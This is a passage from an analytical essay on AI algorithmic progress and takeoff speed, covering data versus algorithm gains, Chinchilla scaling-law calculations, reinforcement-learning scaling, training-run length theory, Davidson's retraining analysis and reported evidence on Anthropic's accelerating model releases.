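Mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, is a more important case. Gundlach and colleagues assume, based on earlier studies, that it saves at most a factor of 2 at any scale. Forethought cites two other papers that estimate a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7 at 10²² FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but in both papers the saving grows with compute. If that is right, even more of the past progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

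### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments can't show what better data contributes. They also measured loss, but better data may mainly improve performance on tasks.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) is Epoch AI's main source for the view that data explains most of the progress. Developers used to train on raw, messy web text. Now they process it heavily and add synthetic text that other models write for the tasks developers care about. Surge AI, a data supplier, has reported revenue of over $1 billion, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data-related costs, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. This spending shows that companies value data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves them. A stronger point is that capabilities kept improving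 over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

Epoch AI isn't fully convinced, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Beren also thinks that algorithms have begun to contribute more, pointing to new forms of attention and to the optimizer Muon, a rival to AdamW. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it needed both new algorithms and base models good enough to succeed at some tasks, and Beren attributes their quality partly to data.

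The most direct test so far is Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public model recipe, covering architecture and training method, and one public dataset. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the same change in recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

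Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute savings don't multiply. They estimate a combined saving of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold.

They doubt that the 12-fold figure applies to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from training only on the best text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Most of the datasets they compared are also different selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from further selection are limited. Many of the changes in the recipes are meant to keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, rather than to save compute, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP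 barely measures that benefit.

Better data probably explains much of the catch-up progress, though distillation and reasoning at length must account for some of it. The compute needed to match an existing model has fallen more than tenfold a year, which could hardly have happened if nearly all gains required larger training runs.

### What small experiments can find

Large training runs are expensive, so researchers test most ideas in small ones. This would matter even more in a takeoff with a fixed supply of chips. If an improvement appears only at scale, researchers can't use small experiments to find it or confirm that it works.

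Small experiments can also favour the wrong idea. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) documents an example in the selection of images and captions for training. In short training runs, keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. The order reversed when training was 20 times longer, because the model had seen the small, high-quality set too many times.

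Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found a similar reversal in language models. They compared a 670-million-token sample of web text with five filtered versions of it. With a 15-million-parameter model, most of the filtered versions beat the full sample however long the model trained. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the full sample eventually did best. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

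However, Mohri and colleagues could anticipate the reversal. The pattern held as they scaled up their experiments 100-fold, and they used it to predict that, from about 10³⁰ FLOP, training on a pool of 240 trillion tokens would work better without filtering. Nobody can check this prediction yet, because that is about 10,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that Forethought gives for current training runs. But their results suggest that small experiments can reveal scale dependence if researchers run them at several sizes and look at the trend.

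Gundlach and colleagues' own results support this. Their final experiments took only three days on eight V100 chips, which were already several generations old, yet they showed the transformer's steeper slope. The transformer was well ahead even at the smallest budgets. Most of the other changes they studied had similar effects across the sizes they tested, so a small run would have been a fair guide. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, similarly argues that many past improvements in datasets look like ones automated researchers could find by training small models on different data and comparing the results.

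These successes are partly hindsight, since Gundlach and colleagues already knew which architecture had won. Kaplan and colleagues looked at the trend across model sizes and still recommended the wrong balance of parameters and data, partly because their models were too small. A trend also doesn't help if an idea has no measurable effect below some threshold. In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a problem produces no successful attempts to reinforce. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. Researchers might have had the idea then, but would have needed a much larger model to learn that it worked.

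Scale dependence therefore makes past progress a poor guide to a takeoff with fixed compute. Progress might be slower, since much of the past gain came from growth in training runs. Forethought points out that it could also be faster, because each increase in scale may make new improvements discoverable. A company that had reached 10³² FLOP before its compute stopped growing might find many algorithms that nobody could have identified at 10²⁷.

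## How does a more efficient algorithm become a more capable model?

A developer with a better pretraining method can train a new model that matches an existing one with less compute, or use its full compute budget to train a better one. The method doesn't improve models that have already been trained.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect spreads existing capabilities to developers with smaller budgets. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The performance effect raises the frontier, because the biggest spenders can use the same improvement to train the most capable model. Smaller developers can therefore match last year's models but not the current leader's,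 unless performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for any developer to stay ahead. This assumes that every developer gets the improvement. A leader extends its lead if it keeps its algorithms secret, and shares its capability with other developers if it publishes its model's parameters.

A company can also use the gain to run models (inference). The compute a model needs for each token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a smaller model that performs equally well leaves chips free for more copies. More copies get more work done, but no single copy can do anything new. The company can instead let each copy generate more tokens before it answers. This can raise the frontier of capability, but every answer requires the extra compute. If better algorithms keep cutting the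 cost of running a given level of performance about 3-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices, a fixed stock of chips could run about 27 times as many equally capable copies after three years.

### From compute to loss

The standard scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

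**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

Ho and colleagues added a date to this law. N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of training can remove. The other two terms are the error added by limited model size and limited data. On a fixed compute budget, a developer can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early and gave poor values for the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted them again:

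**L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366**

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075, for a loss of 1.974. With ten times the compute, the best split increases both parameters and tokens by a factor of about √10, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion. The penalties fall to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss falls to 1.921. An algorithm with a compute multiplier of 10 would reach the same loss with Chinchilla's original compute.

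The total loss has fallen by less than 3%, but the part that training can remove has fallen by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. A tenfold gain reduces the removable part by the same proportion at any scale. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, the removable part is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.178) here, and 10^(−0.178) is 0.66. A second tenfold gain would reduce it to 0.069, and a third gain would reduce it to 0.046.

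The exact figures are uncertain. With the original constants and the same split, the first fall would be 0.067 instead of 0.053. The formula is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions got worse the further it was extrapolated to larger runs.

The formula also shows how much extra training compute a smaller model needs to match a larger one. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and that developers deliberately train smaller models on far more text to reduce the compute needed to run them. By the formula, a 35-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens. It would take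 30% more compute to train than Chinchilla, but half as much to run.

### From loss to capability

A small fall in the average loss can reflect a large improvement on a few important tokens. A fall of 0.053 raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. This is an average over all tokens, and predicting most of them is a matter of spelling, grammar or common phrases. If the whole improvement came from one token in 42, say the decisive steps in calculations, the probability of getting those tokens right could rise from 10% to 90%.

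Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model, shows how much a small difference in loss can matter. Gopher used about the same compute but had more parameters (280 billion) and fewer training tokens (300 billion). The formula puts Chinchilla's loss just 0.026 lower, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the general knowledge test MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. By the same formula, a run with a good balance of parameters and tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute, a compute multiplier of about 2.

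Long tasks magnify small improvements further. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task without error in 13% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37%, so a gain of one percentage point per step almost triples its success rate on the whole task.

An index such as the ECI smooths out these jumps because it combines many benchmarks, and only some of them are in their steep middle range at any time. In the paper behind the ECI, capability is modeled as a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Multiplying effective compute by the same factor each year adds the same amount to its logarithm, so the index rises by the same number of points each year. Steady gains on the index therefore require exponential growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, three years of equal gains require a thousandfold increase. The straight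 line is only an approximation.

### Gains without new pretraining

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, often with little additional compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses published results to express such improvements as compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was at least about 20.

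| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| An agent that delegates subtasks and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80× |
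| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

The last row shows that these are not necessarily gains in general ability. InstructGPT became far better at doing what users asked, which base models do badly, but no better at many other things. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. They also didn't know how far the gains would add up, or whether the gains would grow or shrink in larger models.

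Those results describe the models of 2023 and earlier. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train step-by-step thinking into the models themselves. Epoch AI's *quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to OpenAI's o1 in 2025. It fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for earlier GPT models, and used the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on a set of very hard science questions. For the change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

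Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could estimate how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking. Each accounted for roughly half on a logarithmic scale. Even without extended thinking, the new model wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as the old one, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. The new model therefore used 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer to reach performance that would otherwise have needed about ten times the pretraining compute. The estimate assumes that the newer Claude was the older one plus reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken barely benefited.

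Researchers know less about how reinforcement learning scales than about pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question, mostly with maths problems. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

**pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)**

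C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s equal to 1, a run with compute M gets half the possible gain, a run with ten times as much compute gets 91%, and a run with a hundred times as much gets 99%. A compute multiplier of 10 therefore adds a lot in the middle of the curve and almost nothing near the top. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half.

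Some of the tested changes only made training reach the same performance ceiling sooner, but others raised it. For instance, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of compute would have taken the old method to 0.6, so this improvement has no compute multiplier at that level. Effective compute is a poor measure of such advances, which may be the ones that matter most.

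*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the pass rate plateaus only well beyond the compute most developers can afford, and that until then it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Its forecasts were reliable in maths up to twice the compute used to fit them, but less reliable in coding and planning.

Part of the recent gain may be a one-off, because reinforcement learning started from such a small base. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, a company can scale up reinforcement learning tenfold fairly cheaply, but a 27-fold increase would take as much compute as pretraining. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that this explains why METR's time horizons had begun to grow about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. Its author expected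 growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending, but said that longer thinking might also have driven some of the acceleration.

### From effective compute to research labour

If AI systems can do research, an efficiency gain can be measured by how much it expands and improves the AI workforce. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that once AI can do all of AI research, each tenfold gain in effective compute would provide 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times faster and 1.2 standard deviations more able. The standard deviation here is that of ability among people in the same profession.

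The gains compound over the six tenfold steps in a million-fold increase, giving about 1,000 times as many copies (3⁶ is 729, which he rounds up), each about 4 times faster and 7.2 standard deviations more able. He starts from 20,000 AI researchers, each nearly as good as the best human and working at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million people. He ends with 20 million at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion people, each about 6 standard deviations better than the best human. If algorithms improved 3- to 10-fold a year, as they may have done recently at the frontier, a million-fold gain would take 6 to 13 years.

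A single algorithmic gain could quite plausibly provide both more copies of a model and better ones, based on a rough calculation with the scaling law. Suppose a tenfold multiplier cuts the parameters and the data needed by √10 each. The company could then train a model with 22 billion parameters that performs like an older one with 70 billion, and run 3.2 times as many copies. If it used the rest of Chinchilla's training compute on extra data, the loss would be 1.931, which would have taken 6 times Chinchilla's compute with the old algorithms.

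It doesn't hold over six steps. If the company keeps shrinking the model to get 1,000 times the copies, the size penalty never falls, and extra data soon stops helping. By the formula, the final model would be only as good as one trained with about 38 times the original compute. At Greenblatt's rate, that is worth about 2 standard deviations, not 7. The formula is unreliable this far outside the data it was fitted to, and it covers only pretraining. Even so, the check suggests his estimate depends on large gains from elsewhere, such as reinforcement learning or methods that let models need less compute to run without making them worse.

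Greenblatt's figure for ability is also uncertain. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on five school and university entrance exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. That averages 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, but GPT-4 was also much more expensive to run, so the comparison shows a gain in ability without any gain in the number of copies that can be run. OpenAI's successive reasoning models improved by about one standard deviation each on competitive programming and maths, where automatic grading helps most. Greenblatt raises his estimate slightly because of looser analogies, such as the relation between brain size and IQ in humans. Exam results are weak evidence about research ability, since AI systems might far exceed people at some research subtasks and lag at others.

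Greenblatt also tried measuring ability by rank. In this version, each tenfold step improves an AI's rank in its profession 20-fold, and an AI that is already the best improves as if it were the best across many Earths. In a profession of 2 million people, a million-fold gain would put the AI 2 to 3 standard deviations above the best human, instead of about 6. Greenblatt prefers the more aggressive version overall but thinks rank may fit better around the level of top humans. There is no data from beyond the human range to show which version is more accurate.

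Only a factor of 5 in Greenblatt's starting speed of 50 comes from faster thinking. The rest comes from working around the clock (a factor of 3), better coordination (2) and switching between cheaper and more expensive models (2). Together these factors give 60, which he rounds down to 50. Multiplying copies by speed to get a headcount also treats a thousand researchers working side by side as equal to one researcher working a thousand times faster, although some work has to happen in sequence.

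A company also couldn't get a million-fold gain from a single training run. It would need several generations of models, and Greenblatt expects fitting them into a year would mean shorter runs, which suit smaller and faster models better than the most capable ones.

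## How do decisions about training runs limit the pace?

Even if AI systems discovered better pretraining methods every day, those methods would not make them more capable until a new model was trained. The length of that wait depends partly on chip speed and partly on decisions about which ideas to include, when to start training, how much compute to commit and when to stop.

### From idea to model

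Researchers usually test an idea by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and comparing their losses. They drop the idea if the gain is too small. Otherwise, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes, because some gains shrink with scale and others appear only in larger models. They also test promising ideas together, since the gains often don't multiply. They then decide which changes are reliable enough to include in the main run's recipe, meaning its architecture, data and training method. Once they fix the recipe, most later ideas have to wait for the next model.

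The company then commits a cluster, a large group of connected chips, for weeks or months. It chooses the size of the run and the start date, and larger runs can take longer to prepare. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, on a model that needed more compute than any one cluster had available. OpenAI had to train it across several clusters, which required changes to the software it had used for GPT-4.

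Chips fail during a run, so the training program regularly saves the model's parameters. When something goes wrong, staff decide whether to continue, go back to an earlier save or abandon the run. Meta's team could train its OPT model on 128 machines for only a day or two at a time before failures required manual repairs (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, *The longest training run*, 2022).

In post-training, the company chooses which skills to train and how long to train them, and it may have to build the practice tasks first. Finally, it evaluates the model and decides whether to release it, use it only internally, train it further or set it aside. A disappointing result can set the company back by many months. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

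### When to start

Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting early gives it more days of computation, but starting late gives it better chips and algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues worked out the best compromise. Let g be the yearly growth rate of the effective compute that the company can get from each day of training. If it starts at time S, finishes at the deadline T, and keeps the same chips and algorithms throughout, then:

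**effective compute of the run = k · e^(gS) · (T − S)**

Here k is a constant, e^(gS) is the quality of the chips and algorithms available at the start, and T − S is the length of the run. A short delay of d years raises the quality by a fraction gd and cuts the length by a fraction d/(T − S). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the run would last longer than 1/g, and the best length is:

**T − S = 1/g**

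Any longer run loses to one that starts later and finishes on the same day. The limit depends on what improves while the company waits:

| What improves | Growth rate per year (g) | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

In the last case, a 12-month run and a 3-month run that end on the same day have the same effective compute, because the shorter run gets four times as much from each day. A 6.5-month run beats both by about 26%. The penalty for missing the best length is therefore fairly small, including for a company that trains for half or a quarter of the maximum length.

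Companies can also add new chips during a run as money comes in. This gives them no reason to wait for a bigger budget, so the limit returns to 3.6 years if only chips and budgets are growing. But they may have to keep the algorithms they started with. Epoch AI added this case to the analysis in May 2026 and found a limit of 10.2 months when algorithms improve too.

These limits use Hernandez and Brown's old figure for image classification algorithms, equivalent to a 1.7-fold improvement a year. If frontier algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the limit for chips and algorithms together falls from 1.2 years to 8.7 months, and at 10-fold a year it falls to 4.6 months. When Epoch AI later updated the calculation, it also used chips and algorithms together as its main case.

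The formula assumes a fixed deadline, though researchers are often willing to wait longer for a better result. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive new model in any quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. They also expect real runs to be shorter than the formula suggests, because companies don't like to tie up money for long when progress is unpredictable, and because a company that rents a small share of a cloud provider's chips can wait until near the deadline and then train briefly on many chips.

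*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the theory with past runs. The runs' lengths were consistent with every limit except the shortest, but the data didn't support the theory's account of how researchers behave. In a comment on the critique, a researcher from Epoch AI reported that runs had been getting about 30% longer each year for a decade, with recent large ones often taking up to 90 days. If that trend continued, runs would last about nine months by 2030. The researcher still thought the theory's argument gave a good upper bound on length, though it wasn't the only consideration in choosing one.

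That seems right to me only for the upper bound on run length. Developers who were already training for as long as was useful would shorten their runs as progress sped up, but for a decade developers lengthened theirs. A 90-day run is also well below most of the limits, so until recently the theory probably had little influence on how long companies trained. It would matter much more in a takeoff, because 1/g shrinks as algorithms improve faster.

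### How much compute to leave for experiments

A company also needs its chips to test ideas, generate data and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or running models for users.

In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025. These totals cover both experiments and final training runs. They are rough because they come from projections reported by *The Information*, and the 2024 figure also depends on an assumption about how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over several years.

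A single final training run takes up a small part of a lab's yearly research compute budget. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. That would be a tenth of OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute in 2024. But a run needs its chips all at once, so a 90-day run that uses a tenth of the year's compute occupies about 40% of the chips while it lasts. Starting a run therefore means postponing many experiments, some of which might have improved the next training recipe.

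These estimates don't separate out the compute that companies spend on generating data. That compute is also hard to count, because a large model may generate training text for a smaller one, and as with distillation, it's unclear whether to include the large model's compute.

The division of compute between experiments and final training runs matters for measuring progress, because final runs can take less compute even if development as a whole doesn't. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though its final run was smaller.

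### How large to make the run

Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5's pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in the returns on post-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to train reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. It was also far cheaper, because post-training started from a much smaller amount. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the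 same $2 million of post-training could achieve similar performance. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or keep post-training a smaller model until that model had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the data. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing, and larger models take more time and compute to work through the practice tasks. Staff also have to design and collect those tasks.

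Competition made the delay damaging for OpenAI. Anthropic's models had consistently done better at coding than OpenAI's, and people had expected a GPT-5 since November 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI may also have wanted a model cheap to run, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

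Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company, but its account fits the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 better than the idea that larger runs had stopped working. It also implies that the saving was temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of data or practice tasks could prevent this.

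Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for Claude Mythos in early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that such an increase might explain the model's jump in capability, in which case Anthropic might not be able to sustain that rate of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two* also calls extra compute a likely factor, although Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research.

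METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's wider speed-up since October 2025 for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. This doesn't rule out a one-off contribution from extra compute to Mythos.

### Using efficiency to save time

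A company can also use better algorithms to finish sooner. Suppose it has a 90-day run and finds a method with a compute multiplier of 10. On the same chips, its options include:

| Choice | Length of run | Effective compute compared with the old run |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old model | 9 days | 1× |
| Split the gain evenly | About 28 days | About 3.2× |
| Train the best model | 90 days | 10× |

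The middle row uses the square root of 10, about 3.2, once to shorten the run and once to improve the model. Other splits are possible as long as the two factors multiply to 10. A shorter run doesn't necessarily speed up the rest of the process. If post-training and evaluation took another 60 days, the first option would make the run 10 times shorter but cut the total only from 150 days to 69, so the model would be ready about 2.2 times sooner.

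In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson studies whether retraining could stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while hardware stays fixed. He treats progress as two steps in series. AI systems first improve the software, then use it to train a new model, which does the next round of research.

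Research and training both have to get faster for progress to keep accelerating. Suppose research takes 12 months and training takes 3, for a total of 15. If AI makes research 10 times faster but training still takes 3 months, the cycle falls to 4.2 months, which is only about 3.6 times faster. Even if research were instantaneous, the cycle would be only 5 times faster unless training also got shorter.

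Better software can shorten training runs. Davidson's central estimate, which he calls very rough, is that once AI has fully automated the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The number could be as low as 2 or above 10. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

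The extra doubling matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would mean that two were needed. The analysis also assumes that the company can shorten training by spreading it over enough chips, and that the steps don't overlap. In practice, though, researchers keep improving algorithms while a model trains.

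The formula for the longest useful run, 1/g, leads to the same trade-off. When progress becomes twice as fast, the longest useful run becomes half as long. On the same chips, this halves the training compute, so the company gives up one doubling of effective compute to keep up with the faster pace.

Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models, and these gave much longer delays. They start just after a company has used 10²⁹ FLOP to train an AI that can do all AI research. In one version, every software improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the same model further. Better algorithms make each new day of training worth more, but at first the new training adds little to what the model already has. In his table, the model's cumulative effective compute grows only 2.5-fold in the first 100 days and then reaches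 13 times the starting value by day 200. (The accompanying text gives higher figures.)

The table below shows how many months each version takes until software efficiency becomes infinite. That can't happen in reality, where progress would reach some other limit first, but it allows a comparison:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, if the initial run took 100 days | With retraining, if the initial run took 30 days |
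|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the process take more than 3 times as long if the initial training run took 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it took 30. Davidson explains that the 20% estimate assumes companies have gradually shortened their runs as research sped up. The spreadsheets instead start just after a long run, with software already improving about 10 times faster than in 2025, so they fit a sudden, unexpected automation of research better than a gradual one. From the 100-day case, he concludes that an explosion would probably take more than 10 months, unless companies had already shortened their runs or could make large gains without retraining.

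The 100-day case looks too pessimistic for a company that sees the acceleration coming. If software efficiency doubles every month, 1/g is about 44 days, so the company would do better to start later and train for less than half as long. The 30-day case is closer to that length. However, the company might not foresee the faster progress before it commits to the run.

### Updating an existing model

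Some improvements don't need a new pretraining run. Davidson lists better prompting, better use of tools and quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. He thinks fine-tuning may also count. He left these gains out of his retraining analysis and says they could allow a very fast takeoff without training from scratch.

Companies could also reuse more of the computation from earlier training runs. One reader of the Alignment Forum version of *The longest training run* argued in a comment that when runs take months, competing companies have strong incentives to build on their existing models. They might add layers to a trained network, or enlarge it gradually as training continues. The reader's example came from image models, and the reader had found nothing similar for language models at the time.

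Davidson's spreadsheets already assume something like this, because they add new training to the same model and count its earlier training in full. If the best new algorithms needed a different architecture, the company might have to discard some of that earlier training, and the delay would be longer than his table shows. Updating works best for improvements in post-training and in how a model is run. It is less clear how much a better pretraining method can improve a model already pretrained with an older one.

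### Three models in four months

Anthropic's recent models suggest that one training run no longer has to finish before the next begins. According to The Indian Express, METR identified three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 174.5 for the public model Claude Opus 5.5.

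These dates rule out 90-day runs done one after another. The first and third models finished at most four months apart, but two further 90-day runs in sequence would have taken six months. Anthropic must have overlapped its runs, made them shorter, or produced some of the models by updating an earlier one, but the dates don't show which. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

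Public releases also came close together earlier in the year. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later. In 2025, Davidson had put the usual gap between frontier models at one to two years. Release dates are an incomplete guide to the pace, since a company can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it.

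Overlapping runs produce models more often, but they don't shorten the time from idea to model by as much. Suppose a company finds ideas at a steady rate and can use each one only in the next run to start. If it does 90-day runs one after another, an idea waits an average of 45 days for a run to start and another 90 for it to finish, or 135 days in total. If it starts a new 90-day run every 30 days, models arrive three times as often, but the total falls only to 105 days. With 30-day runs one after another, the total falls to 45 days. Overlapping runs also share the company's chips, so each gets less compute unless the company buys more chips.

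METR found no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times as it received more information. The limits it considered were algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and the list doesn't include the length of training runs. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

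Separate runs therefore seem to be less of a limit on how often better models appear than they were in 2025, but they still delay the use of new pretraining methods. After a 90-day run, a model's pretraining algorithms are at least 90 days old. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, the best methods available by then are about 1.8 times as efficient as the ones the model used. If efficiency doubled every month, they would be about 8 times as efficient, and the company would gain much more from shorter runs.

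## Could AI research speed itself up without more hardware?

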